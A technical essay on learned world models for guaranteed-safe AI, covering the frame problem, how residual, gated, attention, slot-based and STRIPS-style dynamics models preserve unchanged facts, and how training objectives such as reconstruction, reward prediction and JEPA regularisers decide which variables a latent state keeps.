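# Persistence and the choice of variables in learned world models for guaranteed-safe AI

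## World models, verifiers and the facts an action leaves alone

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to prove that an AI system will behave acceptably, or to put a firm number on the chance that it won't. The proof concerns a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, because a physical kitchen or power grid can't be reasoned about formally without one. Engineers can write this model by hand or train a neural network to serve as one. Either way, the model has to predict what actions do, and most of what it must predict is that things stay the same. Picking up a cup moves the cup but doesn't change the walls, the stove or the time of the next train. Logicians spent some twenty years working out how a hand-written model could cover these non-effects concisely, whereas nobody writes them down in a neural network.

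### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification, also mathematical, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate, either a proof or a bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

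One of their examples is a household robot, and a simple version of it will do here. The robot makes tea. It lights a burner under the kettle, fetches a cup from the cupboard and later carries the full cup to someone in the living room. Suppose the specification is that no burner is lit while the robot is out of the kitchen. In symbols, for every time t until the task ends:

not (Lit(t) and RobotOut(t))

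The world model has to predict how each of the robot's movements affects the burner, the cup and the robot's own position. The verifier uses the robot's controller and the model to search for a proof that, in every course of events the model allows, the robot is never absent while the burner is lit.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, for instance that the arm never receives a command above a certain force. It cannot check whether the house burns down, because that depends on how the world responds. Their definition therefore says that the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate, meaning that it should allow everything the real world can do and possibly more. For example, nobody can predict exactly where the person in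 the living room will walk, so the model can allow a whole set of behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against each of them.

The guarantee need not be absolute. A verifier might prove that violations never happen in the model, prove an upper limit on their probability, or compute an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing time grows. All of these guarantees apply only to the model. Suppose the robot's world model contains a mistaken rule that burners go out when the robot leaves the room. A verifier could then produce a valid proof that the tea-making plan is safe in the model, even though the robot would leave the room with a burner still lit.

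Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how doubts about the model carry over to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a task of a thousand steps, this bound is about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it separately. The estimate is hardest to make for the errors that matter most here, because a model that lacks burners altogether goes wrong every time a burner matters, rather than occasionally and at random.

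"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" answers the worry that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply when people can read the model, but a much weaker one for a neural network, whose assumptions are encoded in millions of numerical weights. The paper's ranking of world models by how much safety they would provide reflects this. On a scale from 0 to 5, it places a trained black-box simulator at level 1, models that human experts have fully audited at level 3, and models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law at level 4.

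*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities but says they "remain challenging to construct". The largest public effort in the area, the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed course. Its director at the time, David "davidad" Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved so fast that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and build a broader mathematical toolkit for all AI systems to use. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs, so that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The world model is the largest of those assumptions. Ammann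 also wants monitors that check, while a system runs, whether incoming observations still fit the model.

Writing a world model by hand may not be feasible for a robot that has to work in thousands of different homes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that for very complex surroundings, engineers will have to learn the model from data or have an AI system generate it.

### What a learned world model computes

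Most learned world models do not predict camera images directly. They first compress what the robot sees. In their survey, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe an influential early system that turned each image of 64 by 64 pixels into a list of 32 numbers. Such a list is a latent state, and the part of the model that produces it is the encoder. Writing x for the observation, E for the encoder and z for the latent state:

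z = E(x)

The latent dynamics are a second learned function, f. It takes the current latent state and an action a, and returns a prediction of the next latent state:

z′ = f(z, a)

For the robot, x is the view from its camera, a might be "close the gripper", and z′ is the predicted encoder output for the camera's view a moment later. One image is often not enough for this prediction, because it does not show how fast the cup is moving or what is behind the closed cupboard door. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) therefore defines the encoder as a function of all observations and actions so far, and x in the equation above can stand for that whole history.

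To predict further ahead, the model applies f to its own output. From z₀ and the first action it computes ẑ₁ = f(z₀, a₀), then ẑ₂ = f(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on, where the hat marks a prediction. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. No new camera image enters it, so any information about the burner in ẑ₅₀ must have survived fifty applications of f, and Zidan and colleagues note that errors compound along the way. A verifier that works with a learned model analyzes these rollouts. It works only with lists of numbers, and someone has to be able to tell from those numbers whether a burner is lit.

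A latent state is deliberately incomplete because, as Zidan and colleagues put it, a world model needs to reproduce only those aspects of the world that suffice for prediction and control. That is reasonable for a task such as making tea, but whether it is good enough for a proof depends on which aspects the training happened to retain.

### The frame problem

Researchers in the 1960s met the question of unchanged facts while trying to describe actions in formal logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the situation calculus, a logical language in which one can state what holds before and after an action, and with it the difficulty they named the frame problem. Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Frame Problem*, illustrates it with two rules:

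- If somebody paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour afterwards.
- If somebody moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place afterwards.

An object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. But if we have only two rules, one for what painting does to colour and one for what moving does to position, it follows only that A is in the garden, because neither rule covers what moving does to colour. Both rules would still hold in a world where objects turn green whenever somebody moves them.

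The obvious repair is to add the missing statements, which logicians call frame axioms. For example, an object keeps its colour when somebody moves it, and it keeps its position when somebody paints it. With these axioms, the right answer follows. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so with M actions and N properties an engineer has to write almost M × N frame axioms. If the household robot has 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track, and each action changes five properties, the engineer has to describe 500 effects and 99,500 non-effects.

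People seem instead to assume by default that a property stays as it was unless something is known to change it. This is the inertia assumption, which Shanahan calls the common sense law of inertia. It was awkward to write down in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A default conclusion has to be withdrawn when somebody thinks of an exception, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its color. Logicians built formalisms that permit this, many of them on the principle that as little as possible changes, but soon found problems with them in very small examples.

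The best-known problem with minimising change is the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a living person. On the intended reading, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reasoning about Action and Change* why minimising change does not single out this reading. In another possible history, the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person lives. Each history contains exactly one departure from inertia, either the death or the unloading, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either history.

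The solution that lasted came from the logician Raymond Reiter in 1991, and it does without defaults. For each property one writes a single axiom that gives all the conditions under which the property holds after any action. For the robot's burner, where do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing a in situation s, it could be:

Lit(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Light or (Lit(s) and a ≠ TurnOff)

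The burner is lit after an action if and only if the action was to light it, or it was already lit and the action was not to turn it off. The second condition covers persistence for every action at once, whether the robot fetches a cup or leaves the room. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues observe that the number of axioms therefore grows with the number of properties, rather than with the number of properties times the number of actions. But the axiom is correct only if it lists everything that can change the burner, and this one omits gusts of wind.

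Shanahan judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Philosophers have since extended the name to the broader question of how a reasoner could tell which facts are relevant at all, which is not settled. Two related problems came out of the same work. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, such as a spoon resting in the cup moving when the robot moves the cup. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, argued that handling such effects requires a weaker law of persistence, one that allows the spoon's position to change. The qualification problem concerns preconditions that nobody listed. The burner lights only if there is gas in the pipe and the igniter is dry, and however long the list grows, somebody can always think of another condition.

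### Written non-effects and learned ones

Engineers who specify software still write down what an action leaves unchanged, and some languages require it. TLA+ is a language for describing systems as sequences of steps, in which i′ stands for the value of i after a step. If a step leaves i unchanged, its description must include the line i′ = i. *Specifying Steps in TLA+*, from the website of the language's inventor, Leslie Lamport, says that almost all programmers expect that deleting this line will make no difference, because in a programming language a variable keeps its value until a statement changes it. In TLA+, an unmentioned variable could take any value. Writing these lines takes less work than M × N suggests. They make up about 4% of a large specification, according to *Writing and Maintaining UNCHANGED Statements*, a message to the TLA+ discussion group, and the checking tool soon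 reports an error if the writer forgets one. Other languages reverse the convention. In Dafny, as *AutoFrame* (2018) describes, a programmer uses a "modifies" clause to list what an operation may change, and everything else must stay the same.

Under either convention, an auditor can look up in the model whether fetching a cup can affect the burner, and can correct the answer if they find it is wrong.

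A neural world model doesn't specify which facts an action leaves unchanged. The equation z′ = f(z, a) produces a complete new list of numbers at every step and doesn't mark any of them as one that should stay the same. There may not even be a number for the burner, since information about it can be spread across many entries or missing from all of them. Any persistence in the model comes from training. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe the usual method, which adjusts E and f until the predicted latent state f(E(x), a) is close to the latent state that the encoder produces from the next real observation. If burners in the training data stay lit while robots fetch cups, and if the encoder registers burners, then predictions improve when f preserves the information that a burner is lit. The network learns this regularity from examples, so it may hold only approximately and may fail in a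 kitchen unlike those in the data.

The same recipe can also produce useless persistence. If an encoder turned every image into the same list of numbers, the latent state would never change and prediction would be perfect, so developers add training signals to prevent this. A milder version seems to occur in practice. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) studies a latent world model that trains well when one large block moves across the image. For a task where the movable objects account for little of the change between images, the paper hypothesises that the encoder drops the objects' state and the dynamics copy the latent state forward. If this is right, the model has learned too much persistence, and in variables that leave out the objects.

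One way to address this problem is to learn a program instead of a network. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the model is a readable transition program, so its coherence is "a property you check, not one you infer". According to the paper, the remaining error lies in the specification and in perception, the step from camera image to symbols. For example, a correct rule about burners does not help if the robot fails to detect the burner.

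A learned world model can therefore fail in two places, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give a condition for each. They call a latent world model faithful if its prediction f(z, a) equals the latent state the encoder produces after the real action, and if two situations share a latent state only when they are the same situation. The second condition is stricter than the tea-making robot needs, since a proof about burners can ignore the colour of the cup, though how much a verified model may leave out is disputed. For a certificate, the conditions reduce to whether the model preserves the facts an action leaves unchanged and whether its latent state contains what the specification is about.

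## How neural dynamics models carry unchanged facts forward

Once the robot has lit the burner and turned to the cupboard, a rollout has to carry the fact that the burner is lit from one latent state to the next without camera input. Suppose for simplicity that a single coordinate of the latent state, b, is 1 when the burner is lit and 0 when it is not. Real latent states rarely encode a fact this neatly. How b changes over a few hundred steps depends partly on training and partly on the network's architecture, the form of the calculation that engineers fix before training. Some architectures copy b from one step to the next unless something changes it, while others recompute it at every step.

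### Exact, approximate and typical persistence

The persistence of b is exact if b′ = b for every latent state in some region and every action that should not affect the burner. It is approximate if b may change by at most a fixed amount per step anywhere in the region. It is only typical if b hardly changed in the cases tested.

A neural-network verifier takes a whole region of inputs, such as every latent state whose coordinates lie within given ranges, and computes limits on what the network can output anywhere in that region. It can therefore prove exact or approximate persistence, since both are claims about every state in a region. It cannot turn typical persistence into a proof, because even ten thousand accurate test rollouts don't rule out an untested state in which fetching a cup sets b to 0. If 3,000 rollouts drawn at random contain no failure, one can be 95% confident that fewer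 than about one in a thousand rollouts drawn the same way would fail. That limit may not hold for the plans a robot's planner chooses, because the planner doesn't draw plans at random. It searches for plans that score well in the model, and some plans score well only because the model is wrong about them.

A verifier can prove approximate persistence, but the permitted drift accumulates with each step. Suppose it proves that b moves by at most 0.002 per step everywhere in a region. Over 500 steps inside that region, b could drift by up to 500 × 0.002 = 1.0. That is b's whole range, so the bound can no longer be used to distinguish a lit burner from an unlit one. If any value above 0.5 counts as lit and b starts at 1, the guarantee that the burner stays lit ends after 250 steps, or 25 seconds at ten steps a second. A kettle takes longer than that to boil, and to cover five minutes the verifier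 would need a limit of about 0.00017 per step. It would also have to prove that the rollout stays inside the region, because the limit applies only there.

The actual drift may be much smaller. If the errors were independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they would mostly cancel. After 500 steps, even errors of the full 0.002 would typically leave b only about 0.045 from its starting value. But a verifier can't assume that the errors cancel, and often they won't. A robot waiting for a kettle repeats nearly the same action in nearly the same state, so its model is likely to make nearly the same error each time.

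Long proofs become possible if the model corrects its errors. Suppose that, while the burner is lit, each step also moves b a tenth of the way back towards 1:

b′ = b + 0.1 × (1 − b) + e, where e is an error of at most 0.002 in either direction

If b is within 0.02 of 1 before a step, it is within 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.002 = 0.02 of 1 after it. The verifier has to prove this for only one step to show that b stays within 0.02 of 1 in a rollout of any length. The value of b still varies slightly, but the fact it encodes persists exactly. For a certificate, whether a model's errors accumulate therefore matters more than how small they are.

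### Adding a change to the old state

The simplest way to build persistence into a network is to have it predict the difference between the old latent state and the new one:

z′ = z + Δ(z, a)

The model computes the next latent state as z′ = z + Δ(z, a), where the network Δ predicts the change from the current state z and the action a. The addition copies z in full whatever Δ has learned, so the burner's state b persists exactly if Δ's entry for it is zero. A network that outputs z′ directly has to learn to reproduce b from its inputs at every step, even when b doesn't change.

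*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) compared direct prediction with predicting changes, using images of three simulated devices: a pendulum, a two-jointed arm and a cart with a pole on it. It measured how much of the variation in the encoder's output one second later the rollout could account for. With latent states of 32 numbers and a contrastive training objective, which rewards a model for telling the true future from false ones, direct prediction accounted for 51% of the variation and predicting changes for 94%. When the true future had to be picked out from among 512 wrong ones, direct prediction succeeded 11% of the time and predicting changes 71%. But the advantage nearly vanished in other set-ups. The shares of variation accounted for were 95.1% and 95.7% when the latent state was no larger than the device's physical state, and 90% and 92% with 32 numbers and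 a different training objective. These devices are also in motion nearly all the time, so the comparison is better evidence about tracking movement than about carrying forward unchanged facts, such as the state of a burner that has been left alone.

The method's weakness is that nothing makes Δ's entries exactly zero. They are outputs of a network fitted to examples, and each step adds its own error to the error already accumulated. Nothing corrects b, so the drift calculation applies in full. Schmidt and colleagues found that training on longer rollouts helps a great deal. With the second training objective, a model of the cart trained to predict one step ahead accounted for none of the variation after one second, whereas one trained on 20-step rollouts accounted for 86%. For the pendulum, the figure rose from 59% to 90%. Longer training rollouts reduce typical drift, but they don't give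 a verifier a limit on it.

### Making the change depend less on the state

Δ can depend on every coordinate of z. A model might learn that fetching a cup leaves b alone when the kettle stands on the left, and still shift b when the kettle stands on the right. Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024), in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, penalised this kind of dependence. They inserted a bottleneck between the latent state and the predicted change. Writing E for the encoder and x for the observation, as before, the model is:

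z = E(x)

q = Q(z, a)

Δ = D(q, a)

ẑ′ = z + Δ

The network Q extracts from the latent state a short summary q of what matters for this action, and D computes the change from q and the action alone. Training minimises

‖E(x′) − ẑ′‖² + β‖q‖²

The first term is the usual prediction error, squared. The second is the penalty. It pushes q towards zero, and the number β sets how hard. The aim is to reduce the mutual information between z and Δ for a given action, which measures how much knowing the state helps in predicting the change once the action is known:

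I(z; Δ | a) = H(Δ | a) − H(Δ | z, a)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If q were always zero, this quantity would be zero too, and each action would add the same vector to every latent state. A non-effect learned in one state would then hold in every state. For example, if fetching a cup added nothing to b in one state, it would add nothing to b in any other. A verifier would have to inspect only one vector per action.

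The penalty limits how much the change varies with the state, rather than the size of the change, so an action can shift every coordinate a long way without penalty if the shift is the same in every state. If the shared vector for "wait" contains a small wrong entry for b, every second of waiting adds that error in the same direction, which is the worst case in the drift calculation. The model is also only softly state-invariant, so q is not zero in practice, and a verifier still has to bound D over every value that q can take.

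Saanum and colleagues tested long-range prediction on six datasets, and the penalty improved accuracy on all but the video game Pong, in which the opponent's paddle moves whatever the player does. A hybrid that applied the penalty to only half of the latent state did best on the two Atari games in the test. The penalty helped most in two simulated worlds with nine movable objects, where each action moves one object and the others should stay put. Predictions in these worlds were close to perfect ten steps ahead, and this test comes closest of all to measuring persistence. The bottleneck also seems to work as intended. The positions and sizes of objects were easy to read from z and much harder to read from q, but q held more information than usual about an object when an action affected only that object.

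The results for playing games are weaker than they look. Across 26 Atari games, the average score rose from 61.5% of human performance to 67.1%, but by the paper's own scores, the penalised model did worse in 16 of them. Its score in UpNDown nearly tripled, which alone adds about 6.4 percentage points to the average, more than the whole gain. Saanum and colleagues name a limitation that matters more for safety, which is that the model is prone to ignore whatever doesn't follow predictably from actions, even if the task depends on it. For example, it might ignore whether a burner is still lit if a draught can blow it out.

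### Gates that hold a value

An older answer comes from recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step and update it with each new input. In plain versions, every update overwrites part of the memory and old information soon washes out. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 and the later gated recurrent unit (GRU) slow this down with gates. In the simplest form, the update is

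z′ = z + g × (c − z)

for each coordinate, where c is a proposed new value, computed from the input and the old memory, and g is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 0 keeps the old value and a gate of 1 replaces it.

The gate is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 but never reaches it, so a little of c always gets in. If g is 0.001, the coordinate keeps 0.999 of its old value at each step. Half of the original signal is gone by step 693, and about 37% (0.999^1000) is left after 1,000 steps. To keep 90% over 1,000 steps, g would have to stay near 0.0001 throughout.

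This calculation assumes that c carries no information about the old value. If c is close to 1 whenever the burner is lit, mixing it in restores the stored value instead of eroding it, and the update is the self-correcting one above, with g = 0.1. A trained network may do either. Its designers don't choose which, and good test results don't show which it learned, because both look the same over short rollouts.

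Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, set out to close the gate completely. They argued that many hidden facts stay constant for long periods and then change abruptly. One of their opening examples is whether the stove is turned off. Their network, GateL0RD, computes a number s for each coordinate and uses the gate

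g = max(0, tanh(s))

which is exactly 0 whenever s is 0 or less. A closed gate therefore copies its coordinate without any error. Training adds a penalty proportional to the number of coordinates that change at each step, known as an L0 penalty, so that the network opens gates only when this pays off in better predictions. A count has no useful slope for training to follow, so Gumbsch and colleagues added random noise to s during training and used an approximate slope. They switched the noise off for testing.

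In one test, networks saw the first two positions of a billiard ball and predicted a sequence of 50. When training used only real positions as inputs, only GateL0RD gave reasonable predictions. The other networks improved when training also fed them their own predictions, but GateL0RD still had the lowest average error. With a stronger penalty, only two coordinates changed in a typical sequence, and they changed around collisions, as expected if they stood for the two components of the ball's velocity. In another test, a sheep walked behind a wall, and the network had to retain the sheep's horizontal position for more than 30 steps so that a planner could place a cage where it would reappear. The planner succeeded more than half the time only with GateL0RD.

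In a third test, the most interesting for persistence, an agent gained remote control of a robot when it reached a terminal. In the training data, the agent's movements happened to grow larger over time. Gumbsch and colleagues tested the networks on movements without that pattern. On these, the errors of the LSTM and the GRU rose as training went on, while GateL0RD's stayed low. GateL0RD's memory was constant except for one coordinate, which changed when the agent took control. The LSTM and the GRU had mixed the agent's passing movements into their memories along with the lasting fact that it controlled the robot.

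All of these are small simulations built around facts that change rarely. Gumbsch and colleagues report that the penalty is counterproductive where hidden quantities change continuously, as the temperature of the water in the kettle does. The gate can also open at the wrong moment, and then b may be lost in a single step instead of fading over hundreds. For a verifier, the gate's benefits still outweigh these drawbacks. In GateL0RD's default form, s is a weighted sum of the gate's inputs, so its largest value over a box-shaped region is easy to calculate by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum larger. If the result is 0 or less, b cannot change while the inputs stay in that region, so certifying that b stays the same for 500 steps is no harder than certifying it for one.

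Ordinary sigmoid gates nevertheless remained in wide use, including in the Dreamer family of world models. Schmidt and colleagues tested one of these models, DreamerV3, on three control tasks, where it scored between 668 and 899 out of 1,000. Yet its rollouts explained only about 52% of the variation in its latent states after one second. A controller that replans after every new camera image can do well even if its model loses information, but a certificate for the whole task must be established without new images.

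### Looking back at stored observations

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can work without a running memory. They instead store a list of earlier latent states and actions. At each step, a transformer uses an operation called attention, which weights every entry by how well it matches a query computed from the current state, and works with the weighted average. Stored entries do not degrade, so the entry from when the robot lit the burner is the same after 1,000 steps as it was after one.

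The model can lose information during retrieval because the standard weighting function, softmax, gives some weight to every entry. If the relevant entry scores 5 points higher than each of 1,000 irrelevant ones, it receives only about 13% of the total weight; at 10 points higher it receives 96%. A longer history therefore reduces the relevant entry's weight, unless training has made it score far higher than the others. Most models also have a maximum history length and can't retrieve anything older. Finding an image of a lit burner isn't enough either, because the robot may have turned the burner off since. The model has to give the latest relevant change more weight than everything before it, and during a rollout the latest entries are the model's own predictions.

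In 2021, Gumbsch and colleagues wrote that transformers were hard to train for control tasks with hidden facts. Zidan and colleagues now treat them as one of the main families of world model. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers sample rollouts from a transformer as evidence that it retains and uses past states precisely, but a handful of examples shows typical persistence at best. A transformer is harder to verify than a gate because the region to be covered includes every possible value of every stored entry, so it grows with the history.

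*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and retrieves only those that resemble the current situation. It chooses among them partly at random to get a varied set, so two predictions from the same state can rest on different memories. A proof would have to cover every selection that the random draw allows.

### Giving each object its own slot

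In the models so far, the cup and the burner share one list of numbers, so an update meant for one can also change the other. Object-centric models divide the latent state into slots, each a separate list of numbers meant to describe one thing. Slot Attention (2020) makes the slots compete for parts of the image, so that ideally one slot represents the cup and another the stove. *GOLeWM* (2026) describes how SAVi, the extension of Slot Attention to video, carries each predicted slot to the next frame and corrects it with the new image. A rollout has no new images, so the slots are predicted without this correction.

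Slots limit where errors can spread, but they do not by themselves keep anything constant. Wen and colleagues point out that object-centric models commonly rewrite the full contents of every slot at every step. The stove's slot then drifts like any other latent state, even if the robot never goes near the stove. *Slot-JEPA* takes a different course. It computes the contents of the slots once, from reference images, and holds them fixed while it predicts. What it predicts is a set of masks, one per slot, that mark where in the image each slot's content appears. If mₖ is the mask value of slot k at some patch of the image and sₖ is the slot's content, the model describes that patch as

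m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₖsₖ

An object's appearance now persists exactly, because no prediction step can alter it. Its position is still predicted and can drift. Wen and colleagues report better planning in six two-dimensional environments and four robot-arm tasks. But the design fixes appearance, which is what changes when a burner goes out, while the burner's position stays the same. The model could represent this change only if the flame had its own slot, with a mask that shrank to nothing. The flame isn't guaranteed its own slot, since a slot may cover several objects, part of one, or the background.

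Slots can also exchange their contents. In one example from *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a purple cube disappears from view and a blue circle then turns up in a different slot. This is harmless for a controller that treats the slots as an unordered set, but it would invalidate a certificate that said "the burner recorded in slot 4 is lit". *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes Slot Contrast, a method that makes such exchanges rarer by training slots to match up over time. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) reports that other models aim to maintain an object's state while it is hidden.

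### Listing only what changes

The last mechanism brings the logicians' solution inside the network. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes a state as the set s of facts that are true and gives each action a two lists, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes:

s′ = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

An action removes the facts in its delete list, adds the facts in its add list, and leaves every other fact unchanged. If neither list for "fetch cup" mentions the burner, the action can't affect the burner.

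*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) presents Latplan, a system that learns such lists from unlabeled pairs of images taken before and after an action. Its encoder turns an image into a string of bits (200 in a version for sliding-tile puzzles). To predict the next string, the network converts each bit into an ordinary number, adds a number that depends only on the action, and rounds the result back to 0 or 1.

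Suppose the conversion turns 0 into −2 and 1 into +2, and that any result above zero rounds to 1. If the action contributes +5, the results are 3 and 7, so the bit becomes 1 whatever it was before, and the action has added a fact. A contribution of −5 deletes the fact in the same way. If the contribution is 0.3, the results are −1.7 and 2.3, and the bit keeps its value. Rounding removes the 0.3, so it doesn't carry over into the next step. This is the strongest form of the self-correction in the burner example, and the drift calculation doesn't apply.

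Latplan also requires an action's contribution to be the same in every state, which Saanum and colleagues later encouraged but did not require. This makes the action's effects easy to check. Asai and colleagues run each action once on a string of zeros and once on a string of ones. A bit that comes out as 1 from the zeros is on the add list, and a bit that comes out as 0 from the ones is on the delete list. These two evaluations are enough to show, without any search, that the remaining bits persist in all 2^200 possible states. In rare cases, training reverses the conversion for some bit, so that an action flips it, but such a bit can be identified because it appears on both lists.

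The drawback is that an action's effects cannot depend on circumstances. Moving a cup moves the spoon only if the spoon is in the cup, so the model needs one action for moving a cup with a spoon in it and another for moving a cup without one.

Latplan's rollouts follow the STRIPS rule exactly, but the encoded images may not. Asai and colleagues prove that the encoded images also obey the rule if training is ideal, meaning that the predicted bits always equal the bits the encoder produces from the next image. They acknowledge that training falls short of this in practice and that Latplan's plans therefore have no correctness guarantee. Part of the problem was that early versions of the encoder could turn two nearly identical images of the same scene into different bit strings, because some bits carried no information and flipped at random. Asai and colleagues removed the randomness after training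 and added a training term that favours 0 unless the image strongly supports a 1. Noise in an image can still flip a bit whose value is close to the threshold.

Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, moved the search for the lists out of the neural network. Their system first uses a network to sort images into a finite set of states, linked by the actions that lead from one to another. It then gives a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, the task of finding bits and lists that explain those links. The inertia assumption is among the conditions. For each observed action that leads from state 0 to state 1, and for each bit x:

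x₁ − x₀ ≤ add + del

x₀ − x₁ ≤ add + del

Here add and del are 1 if the bit is on the corresponding list and 0 otherwise. If the bit is on neither list, the right-hand sides are 0 and it has to stay the same. The solver may violate these conditions where the data are noisy, but it minimizes the number of violations and, among equally good solutions, favors shorter lists of effects.

On three tasks with blocks and tableware, one of them using real photographs, the solver found lists that reproduced every observed transition. Plans made with the lists succeeded every time in the block task and the photographed one, and Ajith and Chamzas report that an adapted version of Latplan did worse. In the simulated table-setting task, however, longer plans succeeded less often even though the lists fitted all the data. This is possible because a rule that matches every recorded transition can still be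 wrong about an unrecorded one.

A simulated robot arm also carried out the plans. When it fumbled but left the objects in another arrangement the model could represent, the system took a new image and planned again. Sometimes the arm left an object between two places the model had states for. The image classifier then assigned bits unreliably, and the robot could not recover. The lists still carried every unaffected bit forward exactly, but the bits no longer described the table.

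## How training selects the variables that persistence is measured in

A model can carry every coordinate of its latent state forward without error and still lose track of the burner if none of the coordinates depends on the burner. Engineers choose the variables when they write a world model by hand, but when they train one, they choose an objective instead. The encoder learns to represent whatever helps minimise that objective, and no objective in common use includes a term for the burner.

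### What each objective rewards

Many latent world models minimise some version of

‖f(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖² + w × Ω

averaged over the training data, where x′ is the observation after the action. The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state. Ω stands for whatever further training signal the developers add, and w sets its weight. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared three well-known models that make different choices here.

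DreamerV3 reconstructs the camera image from the latent state and also predicts the reward, the score the robot gets for doing its task. Reconstruction favours visible things in proportion to their effect on the pixels. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, getting a burner's four-pixel indicator light wrong by 0.5 adds 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the squared error. Getting the shade of a 3,000-pixel wall wrong by 0.02 adds 3,000 × 0.02² = 1.2. When the latent state has limited room, reconstruction therefore favours a barely visible correction to the wall over getting the light right.

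TD-MPC2 predicts reward and value (the total reward still to come) instead of reconstructing images. Its encoder can therefore keep a tiny light that matters to the task and drop a large, irrelevant wall. But if the robot earns its reward by delivering tea, the burner matters only until the water has boiled. After that, two situations that differ only in whether the burner is lit lead to the same reward, so the encoder can give them the same latent state.

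LeWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that learns by predicting its own encoder's next output. It uses neither images nor rewards as targets. This makes it independent of any one task, but also means that the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and the target.

That leaves room for the useless persistence described earlier. If the encoder outputs the same list of numbers c for every image, and the latent dynamics return c for every action, then

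‖f(c, a) − c‖² = ‖c − c‖² = 0

Persistence in this model is exact for every action and for rollouts of any length, but the model contains no information about the world, a condition developers call collapse.

LeWM uses a regulariser called SIGReg to prevent the latent states from collapsing to a constant. SIGReg pushes the latent states across the training data towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction, so it penalises a constant, which has no spread. Another way to prevent collapse is to freeze an encoder already trained on other images, as DINO-WM does according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026).

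A regulariser of this kind requires the latent state to vary but doesn't specify what it must vary with. Suppose the robot's data come from a thousand kitchens with different wall colours and lighting. These features vary widely between kitchens but hardly change while the robot makes tea. An encoder that recorded only these features could satisfy the regulariser, and the dynamics would only have to copy the current latent state to predict the next one.

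### When little of the image moves

Something similar seems to have happened in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*. Strohm and colleagues started from PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a large T-shaped block, and LeWM succeeded in 98% of trials. They then built SLIM, in which the disc shares the scene with several small objects, and LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials.

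Under the same random actions, 0.64% of the image changed per prediction step in PushT and 0.37% in SLIM. But over 25 steps, PushT's T-shaped block moved about 27 pixels, while a SLIM object moved only about one because the disc rarely hit anything.

To find out what the latent state still contained, Strohm and colleagues trained a separate small network, called a probe, to recover positions from it. The probe's estimates of the disc's position were off by 163 pixels on average in a scene 512 pixels wide, close to the error of about 165 from always guessing the disc's average position. The probe couldn't recover the objects' positions either. The model's predictions hardly depended on the action, and after ten steps their error was 12.4 times the distance that the true latent state moves in one step. The model therefore did no better than copying the first latent state forward unchanged,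 which would have given an error of about 10 on this scale.

The remedy was an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains an additional small network to predict each action from the latent states before and after it. If neither latent state encodes the disc, this network can't tell a push to the left from a push to the right, so the loss trains the encoder to encode the disc. Average success rose from 0.3% to 34.8%, and the probe located the disc to within 8.5 pixels.

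Two controls support this explanation. When the researchers shuffled the actions, so that the network was trained to predict the wrong ones, success stayed at 0.2%. When they applied the loss only to the predicted latent states, so that it did not train the encoder, success was 1%. Freezing a capable pretrained encoder prevented collapse, but success was only 4.8%.

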